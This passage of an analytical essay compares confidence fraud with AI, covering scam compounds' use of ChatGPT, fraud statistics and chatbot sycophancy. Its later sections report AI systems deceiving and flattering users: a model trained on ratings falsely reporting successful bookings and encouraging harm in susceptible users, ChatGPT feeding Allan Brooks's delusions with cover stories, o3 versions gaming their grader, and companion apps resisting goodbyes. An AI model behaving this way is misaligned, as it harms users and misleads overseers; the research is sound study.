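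These tests measure skill at persuasion, whereas Squire measured willingness to commit a known fraud. A model could do well on MakeMePay and still refuse to sell imaginary furniture, or do badly on it and agree to the sale. MakeMePay also has the problem that a model plays the victim, and this victim has just received a windfall, which is presumably easier to part with than wages.

Akbulut's experiments are still the best evidence on whether AI can get people to part with real money, but that evidence is modest. Depending on the topic, participants could stake a bonus on their investment, donate part of it to a campaign group, or give some of it up for a trial of a supplement. The sums were a few dollars at most. Talking to the model made people significantly more likely to part with money only in the investment experiments. In the policy experiments, it changed people's opinions without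 making them more likely to donate, which is a good reason not to treat a change of belief, or a click, as a sign that someone will pay.

### Stages nobody has tested

A big con depends on the handover from the roper to the inside man. Gressel and colleagues interviewed insiders who describe the same handover in romance-baiting, where senior staff take over to get the money. In Gressel's trial, the AI made the final request itself, so the trial did not test whether trust in a chatbot would carry over to a stranger the chatbot recommended. A swindler who automates only the early stages needs that trust to carry over.

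The convincer hardly needs a language model, since a fake trading site can display profits and pay out a small withdrawal. Nobody has measured how much a patient AI adviser adds once the mark has seen his first gain. Nor has anyone tested the stage when the mark goes to withdraw his savings and might talk to a spouse or a bank. Laboratory experiments tend to remove the risk that outside advice or information will expose the con. In the policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues stopped participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't discover that the campaign groups were fictitious.

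No good experiment has tested how AI systems handle victims after the loss, either. A model might be good at cooling out a mark, or at inventing one fee after another as the Nigerian bosses did, because both require patience with someone who is upset. It might equally fail when an angry victim demands to meet.

Simulations cover longer stretches of a con. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) had models play both swindlers and victims over many turns, in scenarios mostly taken from Chinese police descriptions. But it acknowledges that simulated victims can't reproduce the emotions or outside knowledge of real ones, and recommends studies with people. Multiplying the results of separate trials, such as 10% for a click and 46% for a favour, wouldn't give a valid success rate for a whole con either, because the 46% comes from volunteers who had agreed to talk for a week, which almost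 nobody who clicks on a link has done.

Human trials of the missing later stages would be hard to justify. *The Real Hustle* conned strangers for television, but a university ethics board is unlikely to allow that. Gressel's board let the researchers hide that one partner was an AI, provided the risk was no greater than that of ordinary online messaging. A study that let people fall in love over three months and then asked for their savings could not meet that condition, so evidence about these stages will have to come mostly from real frauds.

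## How much fraud uses AI today, and why does so much stay hidden?

People who have worked for swindlers are the best witnesses to how real frauds use AI, because they saw both sides of the conversation. AI companies can see what swindlers type into their products. The official statistics are made up of complaints from victims, who see only the messages they receive and usually can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote them.

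### Inside the compounds

Much romance-baiting comes from scam compounds, guarded sites in countries such as Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos where criminal groups house the people who write to victims. Many of them answered advertisements for ordinary jobs and then found they could not leave. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminals might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia for this work.

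Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from these operations. Of these, 115 had done low-level work, most as trafficking victims. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans that trafficking victims drew and staffing figures that personnel staff confirmed. There, 87% of the staff found targets and won their trust. The other 13% took the money, laundered it, ran the technology and managed everyone else.

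New workers followed a playbook and often pasted in scripted lines. One Malaysian survivor remembered being taught to give a target "emotional value". In the first few conversations, workers had to learn the target's job, family, daily schedule and investing experience, and their team then decided whether to continue. Maurer's ropers also began by investigating the mark. The friendship ran for weeks or months. Once the target trusted the worker, a senior colleague took over, introduced the fake investment platform and let the target make a small profit, often with a real withdrawal. Managers also secured protection from local authorities, which Maurer's informants called the fix.

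The compounds still use a roper and an inside man but divide the work differently. In the wire, the roper only had to make the mark comfortable enough to meet the inside man, who then won his full trust. In a compound, the people who find the mark also win his trust, and a senior colleague then exploits it. Scripts help untrained people win that trust. Text presumably helps too, since a new person can take over under the same name without the mark noticing. A compound is staffed more like a boiler room, with many callers and a few closers, but many of its callers work under threat of violence.

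The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers used it to polish drafts, translate into languages such as Arabic and Portuguese, and suggest replies based on the conversation so far. Most also described face-swapping software for the short video calls that reassure doubtful targets. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Fewer than 35% described experiments that went further, such as having a model write the opening messages or help one worker talk to several targets at once.

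None of these interviewees knew of a chatbot that ran the whole friendship, let alone the whole fraud. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than chatbots. Across all 145 interviews, people said senior staff handled the final stage themselves because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

Gressel and colleagues expect software to take over most of the work the 87% do, and their seven-day trial suggests that it can handle the friendly part. But the 87% is a share of workers in one division, not a share of costs, and replacing all of them would save the operation only its cheapest labour. Police raids may be a stronger reason to automate than wages. Some boiler rooms moved abroad when they attracted the police, and a compound's owners could respond to raids by replacing their captive workers with software.

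### What the AI companies can see

Company records support much of what the insiders said. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that very likely worked from Cambodia, probably in or near Poipet. OpenAI began investigating it after a lead from WhatsApp. The swindlers ran dating personas alongside fake investment experts and fake police officers. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to make images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. They also told targets to keep the conversations secret.

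Some of the swindlers also used AI to run their workplace. They made advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights and visas, and they kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions. Other conversations mentioned escape attempts. OpenAI concluded from the swindlers' messages that the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. The messages also mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this.

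In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI found that the offenders it banned were repeatedly fitting AI into their existing routines rather than building new ones around it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance-baiting network that often looked for American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and approached them by replying to their posts about golf. A roper, the member of a con gang who found and befriended victims, might also have used golf to start a conversation on an ocean liner.

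A few cases go further. Briefly's *OpenAI shares details from thwarted romance scams, fake law firms* describes a Cambodian operation that targeted Indonesian men. Some of its Telegram replies came from people using ChatGPT, and others came through an API, which lets software call a model directly. The men had to complete "missions" that required increasingly large payments. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude used in extortion, fraud schemes* reports that criminals had developed a multilingual romance-scam bot for sale. These cases suggest that software has started to handle part of the conversation, but not that it can complete the fraud alone.

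Hackers seem to have automated more of their work than scammers have. In most of the hacking operations described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), AI carried out or coordinated the attacks, while people chose the targets and reviewed what they had stolen. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used software that rebuilt its hacking tools whenever security products detected them. Criminals are willing to hand work to AI when it suits them. Romance-baiting may have lagged because its labour is cheap, or because deceiving a person for two months is harder than breaking into a computer.

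None of this shows what share of fraud uses AI. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse. Each company sees only how its own products are used, so a swindler who runs a freely available model on his own computer may not appear in any company's records. Even when a company knows what a swindler asked for, it seldom knows whether any victim paid.

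### Counting the losses

Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), about 27% more than the $12.5 billion recorded for 2024. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) reports $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime, up 26%. The two totals can't be added together because the FBI is one of the sources for the FTC's database. The FBI also counts crimes against businesses, which account for most of the $3 billion in reported losses from fraudulent payment requests by email.

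Much of the rise in reported fraud losses came too early to attribute to AI. The FTC's figures imply that losses roughly tripled, from about $3 billion in 2020 to nearly $9 billion in 2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022, so most swindlers could not have used a chatbot during that rise. Losses grew by about 80% over the next three years, and AI may have contributed to that growth. The FBI's totals follow the same pattern less strongly, rising from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion and then to $20.9 billion over the same periods.

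The small thefts that Herley's reasoning predicts also don't appear in the figures. The FTC attributes the growth in losses largely to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because someone who loses $70 on furniture that doesn't exist has little reason to report it.

For 2025 the FBI also counted AI-related complaints for the first time. It recorded 22,364 (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893,346,472 (4.3% of all losses). The table shows how the AI-related share varied by type of crime.

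| Type of crime | All complaints | AI-related share | All losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 6.0% | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 0.5% | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support | 47,794 | 1.2% | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | 2.7% | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 0.8% | $798 million | 0.9% |
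| Employment | 24,688 | 2.8% | $363 million | 3.5% |

A complaint need only mention artificial intelligence to count as "AI-related." The count therefore probably includes complaints from victims who merely suspected that a chatbot had written the messages, and complaints about swindlers who promised profits from an "AI trading system" but used no AI. Such promises are common enough that the FTC has taken action against companies for false claims about how much money their AI could make. They may be one reason why investment fraud accounts for about 70% of the AI-related losses.

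The count of AI-related complaints probably misses far more cases than it wrongly includes. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud largely to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use forced labour, and puts the losses at $7.2 billion, about eight times the losses in all AI-related complaints. If the 34 insiders who described daily AI use are typical, swindlers used AI at some point in most of those cryptocurrency frauds. Yet only 6% of investment complaints and 2.7% of romance complaints mention AI.

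AI didn't necessarily cause the $7.2 billion of losses. A worker may have used it only to translate a greeting, and the victim might have paid anyway. So the harm AI has done could be more or less than $893 million. The FBI argues that the gap between AI-related and total investment losses demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That's plausible, but the gap can't demonstrate it, because it would look the same if most investment swindlers used no AI.

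People who mentioned AI in an investment complaint lost about $145,000 on average, compared with about $119,000 for all investment complaints. AI may increase losses, but people who lose more may also be more likely to mention AI because they write longer complaints and look harder for an explanation. The breakdown by type of crime covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints and $799 million of the losses, and the FBI does not explain the difference.

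The count may be more informative about voice cloning. The FBI puts losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, at just over $5 million. Victims can often discover the fraud as soon as they reach the real relative, so they are more likely to know what happened than someone who has exchanged messages with a stranger for months. Even with unreported cases included, cloned voices probably cost victims far less than fake investments do.

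The Consumer Federation of America (2026) puts the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. This is almost exactly seven times the FBI's figure of $893 million, and seven is also the ratio between the federation's estimate for all online crime and the FBI's total. The $6.3 billion estimate therefore shares every weakness of the FBI's count. The federation also describes it as additional to its $148.2 billion estimate for all online crime, but the FBI's total already includes AI-related complaints.

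### Why victims keep quiet

These multipliers are needed because so few victims complain. The FTC cites a 2021 paper by Keith Anderson, who found that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. Maurer's shaky estimate that roughly nine in ten victims kept quiet now looks about right.

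Allowing for unreported fraud, the FTC estimates that fraud may have cost Americans as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, almost sixteen times the reported amount. The Consumer Federation of America's estimate for 2025 is only seven times the FBI's total. The true multiplier depends on how often people report large losses. If someone who loses a house is much more likely to report it than someone who loses $50, applying the small-loss reporting rate to everyone makes the estimate far too high.

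Some victims don't report fraud because they don't yet know they are being defrauded. The FBI's Operation Level Up identifies and warns people who are sending money to fake cryptocurrency investments. It warned 3,780 people in 2025, and 78% of them had not realised that the investment was fraudulent. The share among all victims must be lower, because the FBI was looking for frauds still in progress. One of the people it warned was about to sell her house to invest $500,000. People who still believe in the investment can hardly report that scammers used AI to sell it to them.

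Other victims know they were defrauded but say nothing. The best-known explanation comes from Goffman (1952). *On Cooling the Mark Out* argues that losing money does not fully account for a mark's distress. Many marks think of themselves as shrewd, and a sure thing gives them a chance to prove it. People usually protect such a belief with excuses, such as never having had a fair chance, but a mark who comes to believe that he cannot lose gives up those excuses. When he loses the money, the only explanation left is that he was easy to fool. Goffman called this the "self-destruction of the self".

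An angry mark might warn other people or go to a policeman whom the gang had not paid. So one of the con men sometimes stayed behind as the "cooler" and helped the mark see what had happened in a less painful way. He had usually befriended the mark already, which gave him a reason to stay. Goffman describes several ways people console someone after a failure. They may let the person rage until the anger weakens, stall by keeping out of the way or suggesting that the loss is not yet certain, or offer a second chance. The two sides may also reach an unspoken bargain in which the loser leaves quietly and nobody else finds out. On this account, silence benefits the mark as well as the swindler, because the mark may have failed in his own eyes but can still look shrewd to everyone else.

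Goffman's essay is an argument, not a study of victims. He took most of his criminal terms from Maurer and Sutherland, so he adds little independent evidence about con men, and most of his examples are people who have lost jobs, promotions or lovers. He also shared the con men's view that marks are eager for easy money, but his reasoning also applies to victims who weren't greedy. Someone who has lost money to a false lover may also have to give up the belief that they were loved, and a careful person who obeyed a fake bank official may no longer see themselves as careful.

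Victims have reasons besides shame to stay silent, and Anderson's 4.8% figure doesn't measure their motives. When the loss is small, the simplest explanation is that complaining takes time and seldom gets the money back. A victim who thought he was taking part in a crime would have to confess to it when he reported the fraud. Sextortion victims may fear that the swindler will carry out his threat. The FBI says that shame, fear and confusion often keep these victims from asking for help, although it received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion in 2025.

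Goffman's argument also suggests that the FBI's AI count could be inflated. People who have lost their savings need an explanation they can live with, and saying that advanced technology deceived them is less humiliating than saying a stranger with a script did. Some complaints may mention AI for that reason. Nobody seems to have tested this, and doing so would be difficult without access to the swindlers' side of the conversation.

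### When the swindler comes back

In the wire, the con men cooled out the mark after they had taken his money. Online investment swindlers can stall the mark while they keep charging him. Gressel and colleagues report that when he tries to withdraw his supposed profits, he meets a frozen account, a "system error" or a new fee. Each obstacle suggests that the money still exists, so he doesn't have to accept the loss, and he may pay again. The practice combines the stalling Goffman described with the boiler-room reloader's habit of returning to people who have already paid.

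After the fees, victims often face a second fraud, the recovery scam, in which someone offers to get the lost money back, usually for a payment in advance. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about these scams from people who had lost money in cryptocurrency, with losses of $1.4 billion. That sum may include losses from the earlier fraud, so it may overstate what the recovery swindlers took. Among complainants who gave their age, people aged 60 and over accounted for almost half of the losses. The swindlers pose as law firms, recovery companies and government officials, and the FBI has warned people about impostors who claim to work for its own complaint centre.

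Both a cooler and a recovery swindler offer to repair the same damage, but the cooler wanted the mark to accept the loss and go home, while the recovery swindler needs someone who hasn't accepted it. Getting the money back would also let the victim feel less foolish, perhaps before the family found out. Secrecy makes the second fraud easier, because a victim who has kept the first loss secret has nobody to consult about the person promising to reverse it. The swindler can also infer from the loss that the victim has had money and has paid before, which Herley's swindler normally has to spend time finding out.

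AI could make cooling out victims much less work. A human cooler had to spend time with someone who had no money left, which was worth doing only if that person was likely to cause trouble. An online swindler in another country has less to fear from an angry victim and can disappear. But a model could console thousands of victims at little cost. Delaying them by even a few days might help the swindler, because the FBI says time is critical when victims ask a bank to recall a transfer. The insiders in Gressel's interviews did not describe a chatbot cooling out victims, and OpenAI did not report it in the Poipet network.

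Other evidence also suggests that swindlers use AI to create the false identities that a recovery scam needs. Briefly reports that OpenAI banned a group of accounts whose users posed as law firms, lawyers and American law enforcement and asked ChatGPT for fake New York State Bar Association credentials. The FBI has warned of such disguises in recovery scams, though swindlers could use them for other frauds too. They would be useful against a victim who has become more careful and wants proof, like the guarded buyer in Squire's experiment.

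## Can a chatbot manipulate its user with no swindler behind it?

In every fraud described so far, somebody wanted the victim's money. The Florida Attorney General's (2026) lawsuit against OpenAI gives an account with no such person. Allan Brooks, who had never completed high school, was talking to ChatGPT about mathematics when it told him, "You've just pierced the veil". It suggested trying his ideas on a well-known unsolved problem and said he would need a paid subscription to work them out fully. He bought one immediately. When he asked whether they were only role-playing, it assured him they weren't. It said he had broken modern cryptography and should warn government agencies. When the agencies didn't reply, it said at least one of them was probably watching him. It also offered him cover stories to tell his family. After some weeks, Brooks found out none of it was true.

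Florida's complaint takes this account largely from a magazine article and gives only one side. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went through the chat logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. The story resembles a con in many ways, with praise, a secret, a payment, a reason to keep quiet and an explanation for every setback. Yet Florida blames the way OpenAI designed the product and doesn't suggest that anyone at the company was steering the conversation.

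### How approval can reward flattery

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on its own answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The model answers a prompt, the company scores the answer on several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

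This procedure, called reinforcement learning, adjusts the model based only on the score. If an answer wins approval, similar answers become more common, whether the reader approved because it was right or because it was flattering. The model can therefore learn to flatter without having a plan and without anyone at the company wanting it to.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why users' approval is an unreliable guide to how well a chatbot has served them. People like answers that confirm what they already believe. They rate an answer immediately, but bad advice may do harm much later. They can't see everything the software did, so they may thank it for a task it failed to carry out. A few may reward harmful answers because they want more of them.

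A chatbot can raise its approval rate by encouraging only susceptible users to do something harmful, even if most users would disapprove of such encouragement. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of users are susceptible and that 70% of users, susceptible or not, give honest advice a thumbs-up. Harmful encouragement gets a thumbs-up from 90% of susceptible users but only 20% of everyone else. A model that always gives honest advice has an approval rate of 70%, and one that always encourages harm has about 21%. A model that encourages harm only when talking to susceptible users, and gives everyone else honest advice, reaches 70.4%.

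Singling out the susceptible users for flattery adds s × (f − h) to the approval rate, where s is their share of all users, f is how often they approve of flattery and h is how often they approve of honesty. This is a gain whenever they prefer flattery, however few they are. Herley's swindler had to spend money to find the people who would fall for his story, but a chatbot's users describe themselves as they talk, so singling out the susceptible ones takes almost no extra work.

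### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using models that were small even for 2024. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model that already had safety training, and had other models play its users. After each round of conversations, the simulated users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings before the next round.

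In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, and within a few rounds of training the model was telling them that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it talked them out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In a second setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and the model learned to encourage them. It also learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme, and to leave out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time.

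The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible. Only 2% still rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else proper advice. It did this even when the descriptions didn't say these users were gullible, so it could identify them by other cues.

Neither of the obvious remedies worked well. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.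 The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

The main weakness is that the researchers decided in advance that some simulated users would reward harmful advice, so the experiments show what training does with such users but not how many real people resemble them. They also provide little evidence about long deceptions. The model learned to tell convenient lies, but nothing like the weeks of preparation in a big con. Most conversations lasted one or two turns, and when the researchers tried rewarding results over as many as ten, the training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly.

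### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI unintentionally ran something close to this experiment on real users. Over two days it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions within three days of completing the release, and began restoring the old version the next day.

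The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this change and others, including one to the chatbot's memory of users, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company's first explanation, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But it scored well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy, so it went with the users' opinion. That was a poor guide because users who knew they enjoyed the conversation were still badly placed to judge whether it was good for them, much as a mark is badly placed to judge the roper.

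This is good evidence that the mechanism operates outside a simulation, though it isn't a clean test. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no estimate in it of how many people the update harmed. The failure was also easy to see because hundreds of millions of people got the same clumsy flattery, and the company knew within days. If a model had flattered only the most dependent 2% of users, the overall figures might have looked fine.

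Longer studies with human participants are harder to interpret. Florida's complaint cites a four-week MIT Media Lab trial in which people who spent more time each day with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. But lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The finding is also about time spent, so it can't isolate the effect of flattery.

### Learning to please the grader

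In most training, an automated grader scores the model's output, and the model might learn to work out what that grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a model that follows its developer's intentions and one that follows its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends.

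The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made what the grader rewarded conflict with what OpenAI's leaders preferred. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. They trained the other on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders preferred finishing the task. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

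An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to follow the grader's preferences on programming style more, even when users were supposed to want something else.

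OpenAI had not given these versions safety training, so they were not the model that the public used. The grader was software, and breaking a promise to a supervisor is very different from winning someone's trust and abusing it. But the experiment adds to the account of flattery. In Williams and colleagues' explanation, a model can come to please people without learning that it is being scored, whereas Højmark and colleagues found behaviour that depended on what the model had learned about its scorer. If users' ratings are part of the score, such a model could flatter users when it predicts that their ratings will count and behave differently when it doesn't.

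### Companion apps and the moment of goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. Their makers earn money from advertisements, subscriptions and in-app purchases, so most of them gain when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines the moment when a user tries to leave. In real conversations with three chatbots, users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of cases, and more often when they had talked for longer. A goodbye lets the software detect that the user is about to leave.

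The researchers tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two of them read the replies and found attempts to keep the user from leaving in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellbeing, had none.

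They then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with a bot called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

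| Reply to the goodbye | Extra messages sent | Extra seconds spent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something still to tell | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to hold the user back physically | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Presses for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to abandon it | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

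All five replies kept people longer, and the hint at something still to tell worked best. De Freitas and colleagues report that it increased messages up to fourteenfold, though this amounted to only about three more messages and less than an extra minute and a half. The hint did not make people any keener to quit, whereas begging and pretending to use force did, so a company that watched for complaints would catch those two tactics but miss the most effective one.

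People stayed because the hint made them curious or because several of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back, not because they expected to enjoy it. Among a sample of those who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. One promised to come back after eight in the evening. Some people evidently show software the same courtesy that William Thompson exploited to take his victims' watches.

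In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It therefore resembles a short con more than romance-baiting, which relies on a slowly built friendship. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that tactics based on guilt might work better in a long relationship, but they didn't test one.

The study doesn't establish whether the tactics came from training, developers' instructions or something else, as the researchers acknowledge. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, they talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so some possessive replies may have come from characters that somebody wrote to be possessive. Flourish gave no such replies, which at least shows that a companion app can work without them.

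### What the states allege

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT's flattery to draw people into ever deeper conversations. It also alleges that the chatbot poses as a friend, an ally or even a romantic partner, and that the company gains because long conversations supply training data and lead people to buy more expensive subscriptions. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks* (2026).

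Eleven days later, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reports that the subpoena demands records on how the company keeps users engaged, and that investigators also want details about sycophancy. OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the concerns seriously, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

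Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and promoting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. The states cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarises their argument as a claim that the company built ChatGPT to win people's trust and then abused that trust, which would also describe a con. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times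 discourages them from sharing it with parents, friends or the authorities.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It said no system can be perfect and that it would work with the states on industry-wide rules. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Fortune notes that all of the states' examples may predate it, though the states say it is far from clear that the current version is any safer.

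These are allegations, and some of the evidence for deliberate manipulation is weak. In its complaint, Florida cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Flattery could explain that ratio, but so could users making mostly reasonable requests. Florida also calls sycophancy a "feature" that OpenAI rolled out in 2025, whereas OpenAI describes it as a mistake that the company began to reverse within days.

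### Where the likeness to a con holds

The table sets the parts of a con beside their nearest equivalents in a chatbot.

| | Confidence game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the mark | A roper looks for someone with money | Users arrive on their own, though training may single out susceptible ones |
| Building trust | A swindler feigns friendship | The software agrees, remembers earlier conversations and imitates warmth |
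| Isolation | A guilty secret or a demand for secrecy | Alleged advice not to tell parents, or cover stories for a family |
| Convincer | A small win that the swindler arranges | Praise, or an answer that really helps |
| Extraction | The mark's savings | Time, personal data and subscription fees |
| Exit | The swindler gets rid of the mark | The app tries to keep the user |

Chatbots most resemble swindlers in how they build trust. Attention and agreement make people trust a stranger whether or not the stranger means them harm, which is why the AI partner in Gressel and colleagues' trial did so well. Isolation is another parallel where it happens. A skeptic could have talked Brooks out of his theory, as a brother or a banker occasionally talked a mark out of a scheme when he went home to fetch money. But the evidence for isolation comes from individual cases and allegations, so it doesn't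 show how common it is.

A swindler plans a con so that each step prepares for taking the money. A chatbot can produce a similar sequence without a plan. If each reply only has to please the user and fit what came before, a compliment can lead to a discovery, the discovery to a warning for the authorities, and their silence to a story about surveillance. This is one plausible reading of the Brooks conversation. It would also explain why the story had no clear goal, whereas a swindler would have known by the end of the first week what he wanted from Brooks.

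The comparison fits worst on extraction. In a con, the swindler gains what the mark loses. OpenAI gained a subscription from Brooks, but nobody gained whatever else he lost. When a chatbot encourages a delusion or a dangerous treatment, the company may gain a little use and then face a lawsuit. It gains from ordinary use, which is far more common than harm and which many people find valuable. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier work showing that AI companions can relieve loneliness. The convincer differs for the same reason. Con men staged the win in the wire, whereas a chatbot that has fixed someone's computer or explained a tax form has given them a fair reason to trust it on similar questions. That trust becomes a problem when they extend it to a question on which the chatbot merely agrees with them.

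Con men wanted the mark on a train as soon as they had his money, but a companion app earns nothing from a user who has left. In his essay on cooling out the mark, Goffman wrote that a business that serves the public "cannot take it on the lam; it must pacify its marks." He had in mind restaurant hostesses and the complaints departments of large stores. OpenAI's apology for the GPT-4o update, its promises of new tests and its version for teenagers also help pacify users, although they may be real improvements too. Being unable to flee restrains a company, since customers can leave and attorneys general can find it. But it also gives the company a reason to soothe people who have a genuine complaint. Goffman noticed that the people who do this soothing often persuade themselves that complaints are "a sign of bile, not a sign of injury".

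### Does manipulation need intent?

Florida says the flattery was intentional, and OpenAI says it was not. Whether intent matters depends on what counts as manipulation.

The history of confidence fraud supports the view that manipulation requires intent. Goffman's con men build up friendships "just for the purpose of abusing them", and without that purpose it is hard to tell a swindler from an adviser who was wrong. On this view, the April 2025 update was a defective product. The model itself might conceivably have had the intent, even if nobody at the company did. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning often justified deceiving users as being for their own good. Written reasoning is weak evidence of why a model acts, though, even when it looks like intent. The researchers concluded only that training had skewed the reasoning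 towards whatever behaviour it rewarded.

Judging manipulation by its effect avoids having to establish intent. De Freitas and colleagues checked whether people stayed because they expected to enjoy themselves, and treated the absence of enjoyment as a sign that the influence was manipulative. Goffman also thought that, outside the criminal world, people could become marks when "the operators acted in good faith". But a test based on effects would wrongly include a novelist who uses cliffhangers to keep curious readers up late, and would miss a lie that nobody believes.

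A third approach is to examine what a training process or a business rewards. Williams and colleagues argue that any system trained to maximise approval has an incentive to influence the people who give it, by whatever means work. An inspector can look for that incentive before anyone comes to harm. Højmark and colleagues make a related idea measurable by changing what a model has learned about its grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes. The weakness of this approach is that almost every business has an incentive to please its customers, so finding an incentive is a reason to look for manipulation but doesn't prove that any took place.

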